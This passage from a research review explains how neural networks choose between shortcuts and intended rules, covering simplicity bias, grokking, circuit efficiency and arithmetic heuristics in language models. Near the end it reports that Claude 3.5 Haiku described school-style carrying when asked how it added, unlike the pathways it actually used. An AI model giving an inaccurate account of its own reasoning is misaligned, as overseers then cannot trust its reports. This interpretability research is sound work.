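The formula ignores the noise inputs and the interactions between units, so it predicts how the delay depends on λ better than it predicts the length of a run. In a simulation with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the rule remained strongly suppressed. When λ was large enough, several units learned the rule around step 500, and the network eventually classified both ordinary examples and exceptions perfectly. Its hidden units had split into two groups, one responding to the clue and the other to the rule. The clue weights shrank somewhat but did not disappear. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for a full network with a fixed share of exceptions.

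Earlier experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found much the same pattern using longer products as features. In one task, the rule was the product of ten inputs and the clue was the product of four others. Simpler and more reliable clues delayed learning of the rule more, but even a clue nearly as complex as the rule slowed it down. The delay changed little until the clue's reliability passed a threshold, then rose sharply. Even when the clue agreed with the label 99 percent of the time, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly.

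In practice, though, training data is limited, and Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the rule led to worse final performance on datasets of fixed size. A network may run out of informative examples before it has fully learned the rule.

They also found separate groups of units for the clue and the rule, which helps explain why retraining the last layer worked on Waterbirds. In their experiments, retraining helped mainly by shrinking the output weights on the units that responded to the clue. But when the rule was made up of parts of increasing difficulty, the network learned the clue and the rule at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as *Just Train Twice*, which use the early mistakes of a first network to find the exceptions.

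Batch size may matter too. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on colored digits and found that smaller batches reduced reliance on color, while random noise in the images increased it. They also prove, for a simplified model, that gradient descent on the full dataset favors the shortcut and that small random batches favor the intended feature. The exclusive-or theorem, which also concerns training on random batches, seems compatible with this result because it requires very large batches, whose gradients are close to the average over all the data. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, whereas in the exclusive-or task the clue gains its lead before a separate part for the rule has formed.

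### Earlier accounts: gradient starvation and simplicity bias

The idea that one feature can deprive another of gradient predates these results. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general theory of why networks neglect useful features.

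Their simplest example has two classes of points in a plane that only a curved boundary can separate. A network with 500 hidden units learned such a boundary, using both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal position alone, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

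Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. This has been proved to happen in a linearized network, whose output is approximately a weighted sum of fixed features, trained with cross-entropy on two coupled features of unequal strength.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs, which discourages extreme confidence. They tested it on colored digits whose color usually agreed with the label in training but usually disagreed in testing. Accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on gray images. The network still learned the color, but was less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. For recognizing blond hair, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4 to 83.2 percent. For the digits,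 they tuned every method using the test conditions, which is usually impossible with a new problem.

Gradient starvation explains only part of the exclusive-or result. The network's learning of the rule was far behind its learning of the clue before the gradient faded, because the initial gradient toward the rule was so weak. The theory of Pezeshki and colleagues also treats the features as fixed, while the exclusive-or analysis covers how a network learns them.

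In the same year, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can ignore complex features completely. Besides the joined images of digits and vehicles, they used artificial data in which a feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. A single threshold on a simple feature separates the classes, while along a complex feature the classes alternate in five or seven bands. When one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one, and randomizing all the complex features had no effect on their answers.

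The networks still relied on the simple feature instead of the complex ones when it was less reliable. In one dataset, the simple feature was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so a model using it alone could be right 95 percent of the time. Each complex feature was always right, and networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 percent accuracy. With the simple feature present, test accuracy was only about 95 percent, and it dropped to 50 percent when Shah and colleagues randomized that feature.

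These networks classified 98 to almost 100 percent of their training examples correctly. They had apparently memorized many of the examples in which the simple feature didn't help, as the bird classifiers did with their exceptions. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because none of them used the complex features.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

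The early experiments usually varied how simple a feature was. Hermann and colleagues instead generated data in which they could set the predictivity and availability of two features independently.

For each example, they drew two numbers, one for each feature, from overlapping bell curves whose centers depended on the label. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. They multiplied each number by a scale factor, spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction and added the two patterns. A larger scale makes a feature more available. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, so a network had to undo more processing to recover it.

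The two features were correlated, so even a statistically optimal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. They also relied more on a shortcut with 64 times the scale of the intended feature, even though the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and the intended feature's was 0.9.

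Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had almost none. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. The two-number model of the bird classifier was linear but still strongly favored the larger feature, probably because both features predicted the class perfectly, so the loss did not determine how much each should contribute. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap, and the best linear solution gives the same predictions whatever the scale of the features. A linear model trained for long enough should therefore approach the optimal balance. But a linear model cannot compute the exclusive-or at all, so removing the nonlinearity is not a general solution.

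A proof that uses several approximations also shows that a very wide network with one hidden layer of rectified units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of aμ. Here a is the feature's scale, and μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes, which determines its predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so by this result the network favors the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theorem doesn't give the size of this bias, which may be very small near that point.

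The same effect appeared in images. The researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape indicated the label. The network favored the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. On Waterbirds images, they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its color, although none of these changes made the bird a more reliable guide to the label.

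### Whether the bias is inevitable

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear networks they analyzed inevitably favor available features. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this bias depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The usual choice, which replaces negative values with zero, tends to produce smooth and simple functions of the input.

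Training chooses a different activation function for each task. The function is a chain of straight segments with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network with the current function, and an outer loop then adjusts the function to improve the network's performance on held-out data. After many repetitions, other networks can use the resulting function from the start of training.

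The researchers applied this method to a ten-class version of the images that joined a digit and a photograph. In each of two test sets, only one half of the image predicted the label. Networks with the usual activation function relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10 percent) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using held-out images where only the digit was informative and the other using images where only the photograph was. Each function made the networks rely more on the corresponding half, although the training images and the gradient descent procedure stayed the same.

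This is good evidence that gradient descent does not by itself determine which feature a network uses. But the method requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because the outer loop relied on held-out images to determine which half to favor. Networks steered toward the photographs remained less accurate on them than networks trained on data where only the photograph predicted the label. On ordinary image classification, the learned functions brought little improvement and often resembled the standard ones, so the usual preference for simple functions seems to suit those tasks well.

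The steering also weakened with time, and after enough training the networks again relied mainly on the simple features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, had found a related tendency in networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. They proved that the units soon cluster around a few directions. For data with an exclusive-or pattern, they showed that the bias grows stronger late in training, under an assumption about how a four-unit network converges. Their experiments on joined images suggested that features from the middle of training are more useful for new tasks than those from the end.

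In the exclusive-or task with enough exceptions, by contrast, longer training favored the intended rule. The exceptions probably explain the difference, because they kept some of the network's errors large and only the rule could remove those errors. The joined images contained no exceptions, so a network that already classified them by digit could lower its loss further by making its digit-based predictions more confident.

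## Modular arithmetic, where memorized answers come before the general rule

In the exclusive-or task, each training step used new examples, so the network had nothing to memorize. With a fixed training set, a network can also succeed by storing a separate answer for every example. These stored answers are the narrowest kind of context-specific heuristic, because each covers a single input. Modular arithmetic is useful for studying how stored answers compete with a general rule, because the rule is known exactly and researchers can find it inside the trained network.

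Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, on which five hours after 9 is 2. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum of 113 or more has 113 subtracted from it. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it starts training with no information that 7 comes after 6.

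### Generalization long after memorization

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave its name to generalization that comes long after a network has fit its training data. In the paper's best-known run, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of all the possible pairs of numbers. It was almost perfect on the training pairs within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

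The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. Another task involved combining rearrangements of five objects. When the network had 25 to 30 percent of the data for this task, it needed 40 to 50 percent more time to generalize for each 1 percent of training data removed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose at closer to the same time. For some complicated formulas, the networks did not generalize in the time available, even with 95 percent of the cases.

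Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which several later explanations don't easily account for.

### The general rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 percent of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. The network soon fit the training pairs, and its test accuracy approached 100 percent after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

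The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number as a position on a circle, combines the angles for a and b, and compares the result with the angle for each possible answer c. It does this on several circles at once, and the score for c is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle k, each step from one number to the next is a turn of k/113 of a full circle. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

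One circle would hardly distinguish neighboring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998. With the five circles weighted equally, those scores are 5 and about −2.

The network uses this representation. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 percent slightly improved its performance.

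Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same five frequencies earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation rule. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped during this last stage. So for part of the long plateau, the network already contained the general rule, but its memorized component still interfered with its answers to new pairs.

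### Why a network would replace answers that already work

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the switch by the difference in efficiency between two "circuits", or mechanisms inside the network that compute the answers. One circuit memorizes and the other applies the general rule.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it always pushes the network toward larger scores for the correct answers. Larger scores usually need larger parameters, which weight decay shrinks. How these two effects balance depends on each circuit's efficiency, the size of the score it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). If the general circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorized answers, even when training accuracy is already perfect.

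On this account, grokking has three conditions. Both circuits must do well on the training data, but only the general one does well on new data. The general circuit must be more efficient than the memorizing one. It must also be slower to learn, or the network would generalize from the start.

Varma and colleagues built a toy model to show that these conditions are enough. It has two fixed tables of answers, and training adjusts only how strongly each contributes. Each strength is a product of two trained numbers:

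w_G = g₁g₂ for the general table, w_M = m₁m₂ for the memorized table

On a training example, both tables support the correct answer, so its score is w_G + w_M. On a new example, the general table supports the correct answer and the memorized table supports a wrong one, so the model is right only if w_G is larger than w_M.

Each strength is a product of two numbers, so the gradient for g₁ is proportional to g₂, and a larger g₂ speeds up learning. The simulation starts with g₁ = m₁ = 0, g₂ = 0.005 and m₂ = 1. At first each strength grows in proportion to the square of its second number, so the memorized table gains strength 1/0.005² = 40,000 times as fast as the general table. But the memorized table is less efficient, because its norm at full strength is set to 2 in the model, compared with 1 for the general table.

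The memorized table soon fit the training data. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over. When the general table's norm was set to 4, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

The final balance follows from the model's assumption that a table of strength w has norm w^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at full strength and κ, set to 1.2 here, reflects how quickly a network's output grows with its parameters. For a given total strength, the sum of the two squared norms is smallest when

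w_G/w_M = (P_M²/P_G²)^(κ/(2 − κ)) = (4/1)^1.5 = 8

The general table therefore ends up eight times as strong as the memorized one, which does not vanish. For κ above 2, the optimal solution would use only one table. The model shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks learn the same way, because its tables do not change during training.

### The critical dataset size

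The general circuit does not need to change when the training set grows, because it already gives the right answer for the new examples. The memorizing circuit has to store each new answer, so it becomes less efficient. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

Suppose that, for scores of a given size, the general circuit has a squared norm of 900 and memorizing adds 1 for every training example. These costs are invented, but they show how the balance moves. The critical size is 900, and with κ = 1.2 the ratio of strengths is (D/900)^1.5, where D is the number of examples:

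| Training examples | Squared norm, memorizing | Squared norm, general rule | Strength of general rule relative to memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 225 | 900 | 0.125 |
| 450 | 450 | 900 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 900 | 2.8 |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 900 | 8 |

Changing the amount of weight decay multiplies both costs by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size.

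To test the assumption about norms, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that the rotation rule produced over 95 percent of their output. To produce scores of the same size, the memorizing networks needed larger norms as the dataset grew, while the norm the general networks needed did not depend on dataset size. However, the norms varied considerably with the random starting point, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller norms than the general ones.

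### Ungrokking: a network abandons the general rule

The most surprising prediction is that a network that has already learned the rule will go back to memorizing if it continues to train on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing is then the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

The networks first trained on all 12,769 pairs, then on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100 percent throughout. On the larger subsets, the networks kept the general rule. On the smallest, their accuracy on the pairs left out fell nearly to zero. The change was sharp and happened at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. Many other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks gave similar results, although on a few this size did vary with weight decay.

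The researchers made the smaller training sets only by removing examples, and introduced no wrong labels or shortcuts. The network started with a rule that still answered every remaining pair correctly. Ordinary forgetting in neural networks, by contrast, usually involves training on different data.

The network loses the general rule because weight decay keeps shrinking all of its parameters. As the scores fall, the loss gradient pushes them back up through either the general circuit or the memorizing one. With only a few hundred examples left, memorizing a little of the data raises the scores more per unit of norm than maintaining the rule does. Each such change lowers the total loss, so the network shifts toward stored answers without making mistakes on its training data. In the invented example, a network with 225 examples would end up with a general circuit only an eighth as strong as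 its memorizing one.

In the exclusive-or task, the network relied on the clue because it learned the clue first. Learning order cannot explain ungrokking, in which a network that starts with the general rule returns to memorizing, but a difference in how efficiently the network can maintain each solution can explain it. Varma and colleagues also found that networks that started with the general rule reached a lower training loss on the small datasets than networks that started from random parameters, so the return to memorizing does not look like a failure of optimization.

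### Semi-grokking and the limits of the account

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. In one of those runs, test accuracy stopped at 83 percent.

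Many other runs stalled at a middling test accuracy before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its parameter norm suddenly dropped and its test accuracy rose to 100 percent. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

The critical size also depends on the network's starting parameters, because a network seems to need less data to keep the general rule than to learn it. A network trained from random parameters on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70 percent test accuracy, while networks that started with the general rule were equally accurate after continued training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

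The account's larger gap is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits, though more weakly. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they did not test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still explains grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency, and cites ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions.

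### How long the network keeps its memorized answers

Circuit efficiency predicts which solution a network will settle on, but not how long that will take. Much of the work on timing starts from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which compared training and test loss at different parameter norms. Training loss is low at every norm above some level, while test loss is low only in a middle range. If a network memorizes at a large norm, its norm must therefore fall before it generalizes. By controlling the norm, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

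Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this idea into a formula. If weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fixed fraction at each step, the time needed to get from the memorizing norm to the general one is proportional to

(1/γ) × log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)

where γ is the rate of shrinking, and ‖θ_mem‖ and ‖θ_post‖ are the norms when the network has memorized and after it has generalized. In their experiments the ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. At a rate of 0.0014 per step, close to one they measured, that corresponds to about 1,400 to 2,400 steps. Across 293 runs, the delay rose with the logarithm of the ratio and fell as weight decay or the learning rate increased. They also prove, under their assumptions, that no delay can occur unless the memorizing solution has the larger norm.

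Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm directly. In freely trained networks learning addition modulo 59, generalization came when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then trained identical networks and, once these had memorized the data, rescaled the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value:

| Norm, relative to 54.6 | Median steps until generalization |
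|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every one of these norms, so they did not need to reach a norm of 54.6. Up to a relative norm ρ of about 1.25, the time to generalize grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so a 10 percent higher norm roughly doubles it. If training had been limited to 20,000 steps, the networks held at 1.30 would have appeared never to generalize. This exponential formula does not contradict the logarithmic one, because it describes networks whose norm is fixed, while the logarithmic formula describes networks whose norm is free to fall.

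### Whether the norm is the cause

These experiments show that the norm can control the delay, but not that it always does. A single rescaling of the parameters had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm. The exponential law did not hold in transformers with layer normalization. This standard component rescales activity inside the network, so the size of most parameters no longer determines the size of the output. Truong, Doan and colleagues also list reports of networks that grokked while their norm was rising, and of small subnetworks that generalized faster than full networks with the same norm. They conclude that the norm matters when it sets the scale of the network's output.

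Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with 384 combinations of settings. In 14 runs with recorded norms and a clear delay between memorization and generalization, the norm always fell during the delay, typically to 42 percent of its earlier value. The norm at memorization did not predict when generalization came, but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner.

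Doubling the data cut the time to generalization by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Under the logarithmic law, doubling the weight decay or the learning rate should halve the delay, but Kataria's fit implies reductions of only about 36 and 29 percent, respectively. The comparison is rough because Kataria fitted the total time to generalization and used a different kind of network. Kataria also suggests that weak weight decay prevents generalization altogether, but the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and the experiments with fixed norms show that a long delay can easily be mistaken for a failure to generalize.

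A solvable model shows that weight decay can even work against the general solution. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give each example a weak intended feature εy, where y is the label and ε is small, along with many random numbers z. The model computes

score = uv(εy) + w·z

where u, v and the weights w are trained. The random numbers can fit many of the training labels by coincidence, and w adapts to them quickly. The contribution of the intended feature, εuv, grows in proportion to its own size and to ε, so it takes much longer. This produces grokking with no weight decay at all. If there are fewer random numbers than examples, they cannot fit the labels completely, and the remaining error keeps strengthening the intended feature.

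With weight decay of strength λ, the contribution of the intended feature ends at

1 − λ/(εq), or zero if this is negative

where q is the share of the labels' variation that the random numbers cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers, q is about 0.1. For ε = 0.01, a weight decay of only 0.001 is enough to eliminate the intended feature, and in Gning and Dohmatob's experiments the model did fail to generalize at that value.

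This fits circuit efficiency quite well, although it seems to contradict the idea that weight decay favors the general rule. Weight decay favors whichever solution needs smaller weights, and in modular addition with enough data that happens to be the general one. Here, the intended feature is so faint that u and v must be large before it affects the score, so weight decay penalizes the solution that uses it more heavily.

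### When memorizing comes first

The efficiency account assumes that memorizing is faster but does not explain why. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize the same quantity of random labels.

The time a network took to memorize the labels depended mainly on how much of its storage capacity they would fill. A fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of that capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks generalized without delay even when they had room to memorize everything, because memorizing would have taken longer than learning the general rule. Larger networks memorized faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing, though the match was not exact. A network with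 the capacity for a narrow solution therefore won't necessarily learn it first.

### A slow representation and a fast readout

The delay also looks different when researchers study the last layer separately. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided networks into the last layer, called the readout, and everything before it, called the encoder. During training, they measured how well the encoder's activity separated the correct answers, and compared the network's accuracy with that of a new linear probe fitted to the same activity.

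On modular addition and two other tasks, the encoder improved slowly and continuously, including during the plateau. The readout adapted much faster and fit the training examples before the encoder could support general answers. The readout was also part of the problem on Waterbirds, but on these tasks the representation was still improving.

These findings conflict with an influential explanation in which the network's features hardly change at first and reorganize later. Chou and colleagues also dispute an example from *Omnigrok*, in which a network trained on handwritten digits seemed to grok. They found that its unusual training setup had damaged the representation early, so the later improvement was partly a recovery. Evidence of grokking outside arithmetic may therefore be weaker than it appeared.

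### Supplying the structure in advance

If the network spends the plateau building a representation, helping it build the right one should shorten the plateau. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested this on addition modulo 97. An additional loss made the network's internal activity more similar for pairs in the same group and less similar for pairs in different groups. Some networks were trained with pairs grouped by sum, which is the structure of the task. Others were trained with pairs grouped by difference, a − b, or randomly into groups of the same sizes.

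| Training | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Grouped by sum | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Grouped by difference | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary, with norms copied from the runs grouped by sum | 0 of 15 | none |

Grouping pairs by difference is wrong for addition, but it can use the same representation of individual numbers as positions on circles. The networks still generalized with this grouping. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped pairs by size, which positions on circles do not capture well, and only 1 of 15 networks generalized. Generalization seems to depend on whether the extra structure can be built from the features that the general rule needs.

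Howe concludes that the grokking delay is the time it takes to form the right structure, but the results only partly support this. Random groups force the network to memorize something extra, so their failure shows that the wrong structure can block generalization, not that a lack of structure explains the usual delay. Grouping by sum produced the fastest run but made generalization less reliable than in ordinary training.

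Howe traces those failures to the parameter norm, which the additional loss had more than doubled. When the norm was held at 45, all ten networks grouped by sum generalized, typically 8.6 times as fast as in ordinary training. The grouping may account for only part of this gain, because Truong, Doan and colleagues had found that a low norm by itself speeds up generalization. But many networks grouped by sum generalized at norms where ordinary training failed, so neither the norm nor the structure alone determines the delay.

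### When more data helps and when it hurts

In modular addition, more data always favors the general rule, because no other rule predicts the answers better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, consider a wider range of cases. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions fall short:

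total cost = L + N × E

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples and E is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple shortcut has a low L and a high E. With few examples the model's own cost dominates, and with many examples its errors do. The learner should switch from a simple rule to a complex one when

N = (L_complex − L_simple)/(E_simple − E_complex)

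Suppose an image classifier can use a simple but unreliable shortcut, the intended feature, or a complex cue that predicts the training labels even better but fails elsewhere. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

| Rule | L | E | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 10,100 | 100,100 |
| Intended feature | 2,100 | 0.1 | 2,200 | **4,100** | 22,100 |
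| Complex cue | 12,100 | 0 | 12,100 | 12,100 | **12,100** |

The model favors the intended feature when it trains on between 5,000 and 100,000 examples. Below that range, adding data stops the model from relying on the shortcut. Above it, adding data leads the model to learn the complex cue, and it becomes less reliable in new settings.

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit in an image was smaller or larger than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's color was a simple shortcut. In another, small watermarks in the images were a complex cue, since using them meant learning many separate patterns. As the dataset grew, networks switched from color to shape, and they did so with less data when color was less reliable. They also switched from shape to watermarks, which took more data when there were more patterns to learn. The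 predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

Marty and colleagues obtained the value of L that the theory needs by training similar networks on each feature alone and adding up their excess errors over increasing amounts of data. A feature counts as simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory can therefore predict which features a network will use when their difficulty is already known, but it does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

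The shortest-description account also leaves out the course of training. A learner that always chose the shortest description would settle on the same rule wherever it started, but Varma and colleagues' networks could keep a general rule on datasets too small for them to have discovered it. Still, Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn because the network has already learned part of what they require, as ImageNet training seems to have done for the bird classifiers.

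## Arithmetic in language models as a sum of partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, so they could end up with stored answers, a general method or something in between. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it studied were in between, combining many partial rules that each narrow down the answer without determining it.

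"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat each number in the tested range as a single token, or unit of text, so they produce the whole answer in one step.

### Finding the rules

The researchers used activation patching, replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, brought the numbers and the operation to the final position. The later feedforward layers, which process each position separately, then produced the answer.

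Most of the model's performance required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of these later layers. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation mattered for that operation alone.

To find out what each neuron did, the researchers plotted its activity for all pairs of numbers and checked which answers it promoted. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others responded to remainders (for example, whether the first number was even), to digit patterns or to two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, although the researchers had chosen the categories by looking at activity patterns.

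### How two partial rules fix a sum

Take 36 + 59. Suppose an approximate-size rule favors answers from 88 to 97, and a last-digit rule favors answers ending in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Only 95 satisfies both. The model can add the scores from the two rules without ever carrying a 1 into the tens column. If each rule adds 8 points to the answers it favors, the scores are:

| Answer | Size rule | Last-digit rule | Total |
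|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 92 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 85 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198. With these scores, 95 gets about 99 percent of the probability. The size rule must be accurate enough to exclude 85 and 105, but it doesn't have to distinguish 95 from 94.

### Removing the rules and following them through training

Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on problems it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. Much of the accuracy remained because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from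 irrelevant rules.

Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons for those problems gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At every checkpoint they examined, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced another method. The analysis does not cover the first 23,000 steps, when the earliest rules presumably formed.

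### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a more general structure in some of the same models. The paper tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models were 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent accurate, respectively.

The models represented a number a using a combination of nine quantities:

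a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places numbers along a line, and each pair of waves places them on a circle. A line and a circle together form a helix. On the circle with period 10, a number's position gives its last digit, so 36 and 56 have the same position. The line and the circle with period 100 give its approximate size.

To test whether the model used this structure, the researchers inserted a helix approximation of one number's activity into a run on a different sum. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct sum for the inserted number by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activity and 3.09 for a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms. Later layers combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum and then converted it into an answer. This process closely resembles the rotation method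 that small networks learn for modular addition.

The researchers could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices. The helix also captured less of what the model used in some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

Periodic patterns alone would be weak evidence for such a method. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in how often numbers occur in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe did no better than chance at recovering a number's last digit from the LSTM.

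### Tracing a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from units that are easier to interpret, traced how those units influenced each other, and tested the results by changing activity in the original model.

They found two parallel pathways, similar to the two rules in the worked example. One combined "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92", while the other combined the last digits 6 and 9 into a last digit of 5. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the 1.

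The unit for 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the publication year was 1995. Replacing the unit with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. This rule covers only one combination of last digits, but the model uses it in very different contexts.

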